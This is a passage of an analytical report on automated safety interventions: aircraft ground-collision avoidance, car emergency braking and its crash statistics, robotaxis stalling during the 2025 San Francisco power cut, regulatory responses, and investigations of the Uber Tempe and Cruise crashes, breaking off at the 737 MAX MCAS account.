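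Lyons and colleagues describe the 98% figure as the share of past accidents that the system was designed to prevent, so it is not a service record either. The published counts of saves leave out unnecessary recoveries and crashes of aircraft that had the system, so a success rate cannot be calculated from them. By design, the system does not protect against some crashes, such as those during landing or after a sensor failure.

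The evidence on nuisance activations in service comes mainly from pilots' opinions. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) concluded in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, after the study's first year, that F-16 pilots generally received the system well. This suggests that false recoveries were uncommon, but it does not establish their rate.

Armed forces are still buying the system. Israel is installing it on its F-16s, and according to Aviation Week, the US Navy will put it on two more types of jet.

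### Barrier functions on the VISTA F-16

Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in full control until the last moment and then takes over completely. A newer filter shares control with the pilot as the aircraft approaches a limit. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested it between 9 and 20 September 2024 on VISTA, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses for research. They report in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) that, to their knowledge, this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. These functions limit how a system may approach the edge of its safe set.

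In each control cycle, the filter calculates

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command.

The weight λ is close to 0 far from any limit and reaches 1 at the edge of the safe set. The fallback is a level 180-degree turn. The filter finds the edge by predicting whether that turn would keep the aircraft within its limits.

The team flew 14 tests in five flights, with a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits. They tested several kinds of limit, separately and in combination:

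- **Altitude.** The filter kept the aircraft between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot always retained some control.
- **Position.** The pilot flew straight at a virtual fence. The filter turned the jet parallel to it and then resisted attempts to roll towards it for about 25 seconds.
- **Acceleration.** The pilot pulled hard on the stick, but the filter limited the command to between 0.2 and 4 g. The measured acceleration went past the limit by fractions of a g.
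- **All three together.** In one ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed inside the fence and above the floor, again with slight overshoots in acceleration.

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, but the overshoots violated a stated limit. They happened because the filter limited only the commanded acceleration, and the real aircraft's response was more complicated than the model's. The model also treated the aircraft as a single point and left out wind. An extra margin or a better model could remove the overshoots.

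In the altitude tests, when the pilot kept pushing towards the floor, control shifted back and forth between pilot and fallback, and the aircraft bobbed up and down. The filter also began to act relatively far from the floor. Giving the fallback more authority near the limit would reduce the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control there. Auto GCAS avoids this trade-off by waiting until very late to act.

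Auto GCAS handles a rare emergency, while the VISTA filter lets a pilot fly along a limit for minutes at a time. The filter's 14 planned tests against virtual boundaries show that the method can work on a fast jet, but they are much weaker evidence than Auto GCAS's decade of service.

### How many crashes emergency braking prevents

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or both to detect a vehicle or pedestrian ahead, and brakes if the driver does not respond in time. Millions of cars have it, so researchers can measure its effect on crash rates, whereas the dozen jets rescued by automatic ground-collision avoidance are too few for a similar measurement.

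In a 2017 study, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, compared cars of the same models with and without optional collision warning and automatic braking. She calculated crash rates per insured vehicle year from police reports in 22 states. Cars with both systems ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often, and such crashes with injuries fell by 56%. Cars with only a warning had 27% fewer of these crashes and 20% fewer with injuries.

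The largest study comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers pool vehicle data with the US government. Its 2025 results covered 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 and crash reports from 16 states. Emergency braking cut crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46% in cars from 2015–2017 and by 52% in cars from 2021–2023.

Both studies are observational. People who pay for an optional safety system may drive more carefully or cover different distances, and cars with the system often have other new safety features. Matching car models and adjusting for drivers' characteristics reduce these problems but cannot remove them.

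Studies without good mileage data often use a comparison group of crashes that the system should not affect, such as being hit from behind. Suppose a group of cars without the system hits other vehicles 100 times and is hit from behind 100 times. If a similar group with the system hits other vehicles 50 times and is hit from behind 100 times, the ratio has halved, and the estimated benefit is 50%. But sudden braking might itself cause some crashes from behind. If the group with the system instead hits other vehicles 60 times and is hit from behind 120 times, the estimate is still 50%, although the cars hit other vehicles only 40% less often.

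In Cicchino's study, cars with both warning and automatic braking were hit from behind 20% more often than the same models without them. Some of these crashes may have followed correct braking that gave the driver behind too little time to stop. If a car would otherwise have been as likely to hit the car ahead as to be hit from behind, a 50% reduction in the first kind of crash and a 20% increase in the second would still leave 15% fewer of these crashes in total.

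The results for pedestrians are weaker. PARTS found a 9% reduction in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. A 2022 study by Cicchino found a 25% to 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes, but no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or while the car was turning. Carrier Management (2024) reported that David Harkey, the president of IIHS, also complained of poor performance in the dark when he welcomed the new US braking standard.

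### Braking without a reason

A car that brakes hard on an open road can cause the kind of crash that automatic emergency braking is meant to prevent. In 2015, Toyota recalled about 31,000 cars because their radar could mistake a steel joint or plate in the road for an obstacle. In 2021, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars because a software update could trigger false collision warnings or unnecessary emergency braking.

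The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened two larger investigations in February 2022. One covered about 1.7 million Hondas and began with 278 complaints of unexpected emergency braking, six of which alleged collisions with minor injuries. NHTSA widened it to about 3 million vehicles in 2024. The other covered about 416,000 Teslas and began with 354 complaints of unexpected braking, but it is weaker evidence about emergency braking itself because the braking mostly happened while the cars' driver-assistance features were in use.

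These figures do not establish failure rates. The Honda complaints amount to about one for every 6,200 cars, but many drivers never complain, and some who do may misjudge whether there was a hazard. News of an investigation also prompts more complaints. Emergency braking could prevent half of one common type of crash and still be dangerous in some cars, so complaints can reveal a defect in a particular model even when crash statistics show a net benefit across a fleet.

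### False-activation tests in FMVSS 127

In 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. NHTSA projects that the standard will save at least 360 lives a year.

Most of the standard's tests check that a car brakes for a hazard, but two, both run at 50 mph (80 km/h), check that it doesn't brake unnecessarily. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover roadworks, the type of object that led to the Toyota recall. In the other, it drives between two parked cars with a clear path ahead. The car fails if the system adds more than 0.25 g of braking to whatever the driver applies. That limit, a loss of about 2.5 m/s of speed each second, allows noticeable braking but not an emergency stop.

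These tests can catch crude faults but cannot show that unwarranted braking is rare. A car model that brakes without reason once every 50,000 miles would almost certainly pass both tests, because they cover only a short distance. Yet a million such cars, each driven 12,000 miles a year, would brake without reason 240,000 times a year. Only data from cars in use can reveal a fault at that rate. A tougher test of braking performance could make the problem worse if carmakers pass it by making their systems more sensitive.

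NHTSA's amendment *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (November 2024) requires most vehicles to meet the automatic emergency braking standard by 1 September 2029 and gives small manufacturers another year. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, has asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (April 2026) that the litigation, further regulatory action and a freeze by the Trump administration had left it unclear whether, when and in what form the rule would take effect.

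### Why late intervention works here

Both systems deal with a narrow hazard. Auto GCAS has a map of the ground, which does not move. Emergency braking responds to a car ahead, which usually moves in the same direction and lane. Pedestrians are less predictable and harder to detect, and emergency braking prevents a smaller share of pedestrian crashes than of rear-end crashes.

The recovery is also known in advance, because rolling upright and pulling up is almost always right for an F-16 about to hit the ground. Other hazards and less agile aircraft need more options. Hobbs and colleagues report that the companion system for avoiding other aircraft evaluates nine manoeuvres, and that designs for less agile aircraft use three or more to avoid the ground. Braking is a good response to a stopped car ahead, but its safety depends partly on the driver behind, which may explain some of the extra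 crashes in Cicchino's study.

Auto GCAS and emergency braking each need to handle only a few seconds, because a human takes over afterwards. The pilot completes the mission and lands the jet, and the driver decides whether the car should stay where it has stopped. If the person cannot take over, a successful recovery may only postpone the accident.

Pilots and drivers also avoid nearly all collisions without help, so the safety layer seldom has to act and its occasional failures matter less. This advantage could shrink if people come to rely on the safety layer. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might use the chevrons to judge how close they can fly to the ground, or fly more aggressively because they expect the system to save them. The system was designed on the assumption that pilots would fly as they did before they had it.

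## Incident records of driverless cars that stop in the road

After an emergency stop, a driverless car has no driver on board to decide whether to stay or move. Public records from San Francisco, Austin and elsewhere describe cars that stopped without hitting anything and then blocked buses, ambulances and fire engines.

### How a driverless car reaches a minimal risk condition

A driverless car abandons its trip when its driving system can no longer handle the situation. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 possible reasons. Some are faults, such as a failed sensor, a software error or a loss of electrical power. Others come from the surroundings, such as flash ice or a fog bank, and a few are situations the designers never considered.

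The car then carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre. What it can do depends on what still works:

- If it can brake but cannot steer reliably, it stops in its current path.
- If it can still follow the lane, it can choose where in the lane to stop, for example beyond a junction instead of inside it.
- If it can also check the traffic beside and behind it, it can change lanes and stop on the shoulder or at the kerb.
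- If the fault is minor, it may be able to drive slowly to a car park or depot.

All of these can count as minimal risk conditions under J3016, SAE International's standard vocabulary for automated driving. The 2021 edition defines the term as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition mentions only crashes, so a stop can still meet it when the car is blocking an ambulance.

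Kröger and Brettin point out that a minimal risk condition is not necessarily safe. It is only the least risky state available at the time. They cite earlier work that judges such stops by how often they happen, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves them. A simple way to combine the three is

expected harm per hour of driving = stops per hour × harm per minute in that position × minutes until the car moves.

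If stopping in a lane is ten times as harmful per minute as stopping at the kerb, two minutes in the lane do as much harm as 20 minutes at the kerb. A designer might therefore accept stops in the lane if someone always clears the car quickly.

Under EU rules, a fully automated car may leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks, or an operator, confirm that the cause has gone. The stricter international standard ISO 23793-1 (2024) always requires human interaction before the car resumes. This requirement protects the public from a car that restarts with a fault, but it makes every stop last at least as long as it takes to reach a person. Kröger and Brettin found that the regulations and standards say little about how a stopped car should rejoin traffic, and even less about who should remove a car that cannot rejoin it.

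### A minimum standard for stopping

J3016 sorts automated cars into levels. A level 3 car relies on a person to take over when prompted, while a level 4 car can reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for four years that J3016 should add a "floor" to its definition of that condition, so that some stops would not qualify. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that a car waiting for remote help is level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, it is arguably only level 3, because it needs a person to finish the job.

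Some cars that stop in the road have no better place to stop, just as a human driver whose engine dies in a tunnel blocks the lane. Smith's comparison with a human driver allows for this, since a stop fails the test only if a person would have done something else. The comparison is harder to apply to faults that no human driver has, such as when a car can brake but has lost its view to the side.

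Smith also warned that the term might soon become "mitigated risk condition". This would be a weaker standard, because a mitigated risk need only be lower than before. The older term still appeared in Kröger and Brettin's August 2026 paper and in a California law that the governor signed that September (text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246*, 2026).

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that 130,000 customers were affected. Traffic lights went dark at major junctions, including many on the routes of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

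Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during a large power cut, but they sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and cars waited in the road for answers. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

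*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The two figures probably describe the same events, and the number of separate cars may be lower because one car can stop several times. If every long stoppage happened at a dark traffic signal, there was about one stoppage for every four or five successful crossings.

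Smith noticed in photographs that some robotaxis were blocking others. Waymo eventually suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. SFCTA counts at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand, including at least two that first responders moved.

At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Meanwhile, a city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's first-responder hotline, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

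### When every car asks for help at once

Asking for confirmation is a cautious choice for a single car, because it may prevent a collision and requires only a short wait. But the wait is short only if few other cars are asking at the same time.

Suppose 1,000 cars share 50 remote workers, and each request takes a worker one minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every 40 minutes of driving. The workers receive about 24 requests a minute and can handle 50, so cars get an answer almost immediately.

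When the lights go out, each car needs help once every 4 minutes of driving. The workers still complete only 50 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer once every 20 minutes. It drives for 4 of those minutes and stands still for 16, so about 800 cars are standing in the road at any moment. The cars need help ten times as often per minute of driving as before, but the average stop is 16 times as long.

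Waymo's real ratio was tighter than the one in the example. KQED reported in March 2026 that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43. The example also leaves out further complications, such as the congestion that real stopped cars create, which the cars behind them can have trouble handling.

The power cut made many cars need remote help at the same time. A safety analysis of one car can easily miss this problem because it treats remote help as normally available. Smith adds that a power cut could also take down wireless networks, in which case no car could get help however many people the company employed. Waymo's account points to overload instead. The Star's *After power outage, San Francisco wonders* (2025) reported concern that stalled robotaxis could hinder evacuation after a major earthquake.

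### What a collection of incidents can show

Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, gathered public reports of driverless vehicles that stopped badly or failed to respond to people. They classified each case by the part of the system that failed: perception, which interprets the sensor data; planning, which chooses a path; or control, which follows it. Many cases fall into more than one category.

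The table has 11 rows covering 2022 to 2026. Control appears in seven, planning in six and perception in five. In one case from 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked its narrow streets, so several cars had failed at once even before the 2025 power cut. In another case, cars in Austin pulled over during severe weather but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

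The collection is a useful list of ways stopping can go wrong, but the counts mean little. Five of the 11 rows come from a single hearing in the California legislature. One row describes a food-delivery robot, and another covers repeated stops by many robotaxis. Others describe different problems, such as a car that drove away from police officers or cars that drove through emergency scenes into fallen wires. Tandon and colleagues describe no systematic search. They acknowledge that the sample is small and incomplete, although they say they aimed to make it representative.

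The collection also does not count stops that prevented harm. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 fallback stops, of which 1,000 prevent a crash and ten block an ambulance. The ten blocked ambulances may make the news, but the prevented crashes would not, so the coverage would be the same if the stops had prevented none. The study therefore supports the claim that stopping is sometimes harmful, but not that cars should stop less often.

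New rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) require companies to report immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled. These reports would make it possible to calculate how often cars get stuck per mile, but not how many crashes the stops avoided.

### Blocked emergency crews

The delays in San Francisco during the power cut are the best documented, but similar incidents have happened without a power cut. In August 2025, a driverless car got stuck near a grass fire outside Redwood City, California. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office. In March 2026, a Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance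 on its way to a mass shooting.

These accounts record delays but not their medical consequences. A blocked ambulance may find another route, or another crew may already be at the scene. Still, a stop that would usually be a nuisance can be deadly if it blocks a street an ambulance needs, and the car may have no information about where the ambulance is going.

Getting the car out of the way can also be difficult. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department, told city supervisors that firefighters cannot always reach Waymo by phone, KQED reported. Even when they do, the remote operator sometimes cannot move the car. Smith suggests this may be because remote workers advise the car, which may reject every suggestion as unsafe. In that case the safety layer would block the action that could end the obstruction.

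### How regulators have responded

NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars on 8 July about a "clear pattern" of cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flares, smoke and flashing lights. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", a term safety engineers use when a system lacks an ability it needs, even though nothing has broken. It also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare exceptions.

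The letter has no incident count, technical standard or penalty. NHTSA promised to meet developers by the end of the month and to keep using its existing enforcement powers, so the letter is a warning, not a new rule. Later that month, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to set national standards for how driverless cars deal with emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

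California has gone further. Under rules its DMV adopted on 28 April 2026, companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits (geofencing), and a company then has two minutes to tell its fleet to leave. FOX 11's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* reported that the cars must be out within two minutes, but the rules only require the company to send the instruction in that time. A car that is already stuck may be unable to leave.

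Since 1 July 2026, police in California have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The company responsible for the car has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington (2026). FOX 11 reported that the law sets no specific fine for repeated notices. But the DMV can restrict a company's fleet size or the places, speeds and weather in which it operates.

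SB 1246, the law signed in September, adds duties that start on 1 July 2028. A company must immediately send a technician when one of its cars gets stuck and obstructs traffic, or when an emergency official asks the company to send one. It must tell local authorities where its cars are during a fleet-wide failure. It must also have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions that it identifies in its planning. It must have enough staff to respond to every request immediately, except when a wider telecommunications failure cuts off the car.

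Cities and counties can sue for up to $5,000 for each breach of the dispatch duties. A court can also impose up to $10,000 for each commercial driverless car that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes, but the 30 minutes start only when an official requests a technician. If a car blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes and the crew spends the first 15 trying to solve the problem with a remote worker, only 25 minutes count and the larger penalty does not apply. A dispatcher who is on hold for 53 minutes may have trouble even requesting a technician. If all three cars that hindered emergency services during the power cut had qualified, the larger penalties would have totaled at most $30,000.

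Earlier drafts of the law were stricter. One required a technician to arrive within 10 minutes and a company to have at least one remote worker for every three cars. An analysis by the California Legislature describes amendments that relaxed these limits to 20 minutes in 90% of cases and one worker for every five cars. The final law contains neither ratio and leaves arrival times to DMV guidelines. It requires remote drivers to work in the United States. This requirement does not cover remote assistants, who advise a car without steering or braking it, and some of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines.

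New rules in Texas require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reported in July that a San Francisco supervisor was pushing for local fines.

### The case for stopping anyway

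Operators can reply that their cars crash much less than human drivers do. KQED reported Waymo's claim that its cars have had 88% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in San Francisco. Blocked roads would have to cause a great deal of harm to outweigh that benefit.

This is a good argument for allowing the cars on the road, but a weaker one for the way they stop. The 88% figure covers everything the cars do, including keeping to the speed limit and never driving drunk. It does not isolate the effect of fallback stops, so a company might be able to block fewer roads and keep nearly all of the benefit. The figure counts only crashes, so it leaves out harm to patients when a stopped car delays an ambulance.

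A stop in the lane can still be the least bad choice. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s loses the sensors on its right-hand side, and the nearest free kerb space is 50 metres ahead. The car would have to drive for at least five seconds to reach it, then turn across a cycle lane it cannot detect. Stopping in the lane risks a rear-end collision and a traffic jam, but the driver behind can see the hazard. The balance may be different on a motorway, where traffic approaches from behind much faster.

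At a dark traffic signal, the car has no such fault. It can detect the junction and the other vehicles, and it already has a rule for crossing. Waiting for confirmation may still prevent an occasional mistake, but the case for waiting is much weaker when it lasts many minutes.

### Better driving, more staff or a duty to clear the lane

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests. After the power cut, it began updating its cars with information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This is prevention-based safety because it removes the reason for the stop. The table shows how this and other changes would affect the example with 1,000 cars and 50 remote workers.

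| Change | Average stop | Cars standing at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes | 800 |
| Twice as many workers | 6 minutes | 600 |
| Half as many requests per minute of driving | 12 minutes | 600 |
| Both changes | 2 minutes | 200 |
| Cars proceed alone if they get no answer in 2 minutes | At most 2 minutes | At most 333 |

Doubling the staff and halving the requests have the same effect on the number of stopped cars, but extra staff also make each stop shorter, which matters more for an ambulance stuck behind a stopped car. Letting cars proceed alone is cheap and works well in the example, but is reasonable only where the car's own rule is good enough, as it may be at a dark traffic signal. It would be dangerous for a car that had requested help to determine whether a fallen cable was live.

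Improvements in driving also have to work in many different situations. Tandon and colleagues cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds. But its developers tested it under controlled conditions with a limited set of gestures, and its performance in smoke or bad weather is unclear. Engineers also cannot train a car for situations they have not imagined, and Kröger and Brettin list such situations as one category of reasons for stopping.

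Remote staff can help with some of those surprises, but Kröger and Brettin doubt that they can do so reliably. After a long quiet spell, an operator may suddenly have to handle an emergency involving several cars, with incomplete information about each. Fixed staffing ratios are also crude. In the example, keeping up with requests during the power cut would take about 200 workers, or one for every five cars, and about 175 of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. The Reason Foundation objected to the draft ratio in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* because the ratio ignored how often cars request help. A company could instead train reserve staff for surges and prove in drills that they can start quickly.

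Requiring companies to clear the lane deals with the cars that neither software nor remote workers can move. Conklin (2026), writing on behalf of the state's cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, pointed out that before SB 1246, California law did not require companies to send anyone to the scene. During the power cut, people retrieved at least 63 cars by hand, equal to about 4% of the long stoppages. Technicians could therefore have taken over work that fell to first responders, but most stoppages needed a faster solution, and a technician's van can get stuck in the same traffic.

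Companies could also change where a car waits. A car that is alerted to a power cut can request confirmation a block before the junction and pull over if no answer comes. Remote workers would have as many requests to answer, but fewer waiting cars would block a junction. Pulling over requires free kerb space and a car that can still steer and sense the traffic around it. A car that can only brake will stop in the lane, and someone will have to come and move it.

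## Accident investigations of late, missing and mistaken interventions

Records of stalled robotaxis seldom show what the software was doing when the car stopped. Accident investigators can often reconstruct this to within a fraction of a second, because they have the machine's logs.

### Uber's one-second pause

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise the system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table gives the timeline from the car's logs.

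| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched between "other" and "vehicle", and predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Reclassified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Reclassified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
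| 1.2 | 43 mph | Reclassified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Ended the suppression, sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Handed over control when the operator turned the wheel |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the system never predicted that she would cross. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. The software also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

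Uber's emergency rules then delayed the response. They defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the system followed three steps:

1. It suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It gave the operator no alert at this point.
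2. If the hazard remained and braking within the limits could still prevent a collision, it braked.
3. If braking within the limits could not prevent a collision, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It did not brake hard merely to reduce the force of the impact.

Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the emergency began. Stopping in that distance would have required a deceleration of about 8.4 m/s², which was above Uber's limit but below the 9 m/s² that police found the car could achieve on that road. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² straight away, it would have hit her at about 17 mph instead of 39. But because of the limit on how quickly braking could build up, the impact speed would still have been roughly 30 to 35 mph even without the pause.

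Uber told investigators that it had introduced the pause because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason, which was a reasonable concern. Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed unnecessary braking. But the concern about false alarms justifies the third step less well, because the system had already spent a second checking the hazard by then.

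The NTSB accepted that a brief pause in braking might be reasonable in a system still under development. It objected to combining the pause with a design that did not brake when a collision was already unavoidable, because this left the operator as the main protection. It calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped the car by braking about two seconds before impact. The system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, so the pause meant to let the operator take over began when it was already too late for her to stop in time.

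The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and for 34% of the time the car was moving she was looking down towards where she had put it. The NTSB called this a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The company had also removed the second employee from each car the previous autumn, which allowed it to run more cars.

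The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during automated driving for two reasons. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no rule for handling commands from two systems. The decision was unrelated to the false alarms behind the one-second pause. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

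The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Uber removed the pause, allowed hard braking to lessen an impact, and let braking build up four times as fast. It changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and it put a second employee back in each car. It also changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to account for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash. Most of that improvement came from better prediction, which kept the emergency from arising.

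Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the pause, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and 29 metres from 45 mph. A slower car can therefore get much closer to a possible hazard before it has to brake, so the result may not hold at higher speeds.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

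On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane, which belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise, and Cruise (2024) released a redacted version of the analysis with a law firm's report on Cruise's dealings with regulators. Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from the two reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

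The woman landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after first contact. About a twentieth of a second later it moved off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph before it stopped.

The pullover was a fallback, meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software based its response to a collision on details such as who was involved, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was.

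Pulling over can make sense after a glancing blow to the side, because the other party is probably beside the car, and a car stopped in a traffic lane may be hit again. But after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the person may be under the car, and moving it at all can injure them further.

The software mistook this frontal collision for a side impact because its estimate of the woman's position was wrong. She was so close that the car's body hid much of her from the laser sensors. A side impact called for a stop in the outermost lane, but the correct response was an emergency stop.

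The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have stayed there even though it had misdiagnosed the collision. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software rejected the position as a stopping place. Exponent identified the misclassification of the collision as a side impact as the root cause of the movement, and the map error as a contributing factor. It also found that the car's intermittent failure to classify the woman as a pedestrian did not affect what it did after the collision, because the software treated everything except vehicles as it would a pedestrian.

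A much simpler check ended the pullover. The woman's body was obstructing the car, and one wheel began to turn at a different rate from the others. The software detected the mismatch and stopped the car. Without this check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera had her legs in view throughout, but the software never tracked them.

Remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, while it was still moving, and could see and hear what had happened. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging. Koopman recommends that a car stay still after a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath it.

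This advice conflicts with the demand that driverless cars clear the road quickly. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded Cruise cars may have influenced the design. Different rules for different stops could resolve the conflict. A long wait makes little sense at a dark traffic signal, but after a collision with an unidentified object, it is usually worth blocking the road for a minute so a person can check.

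Exponent and Koopman also assess the first impact differently. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, because drivers typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react to such a hazard and only 0.78 seconds were available. But it calculated that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she landed, about half a second before it sent a braking command.

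Koopman also criticises what the Cruise car did before the Nissan hit the woman. While she was walking through the Cruise car's lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The paths it predicted for the woman and the Nissan then showed that they might collide, but the software checked only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own path. Koopman argues that a danger in the next lane should have made the car more cautious. He also warns readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

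Cruise recalled the software on 950 driverless cars in November 2023. It said the updated version would have kept the car stationary after the collision. Cruise estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a thousand cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would have between one such collision every two years and five a year. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits, accusing Cruise of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise later shut down.

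### Repeated commands on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Cruise car acted once on a wrong diagnosis, whereas an automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted farther forward. They tend to lift the nose when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is already high. Boeing countered this by adding the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

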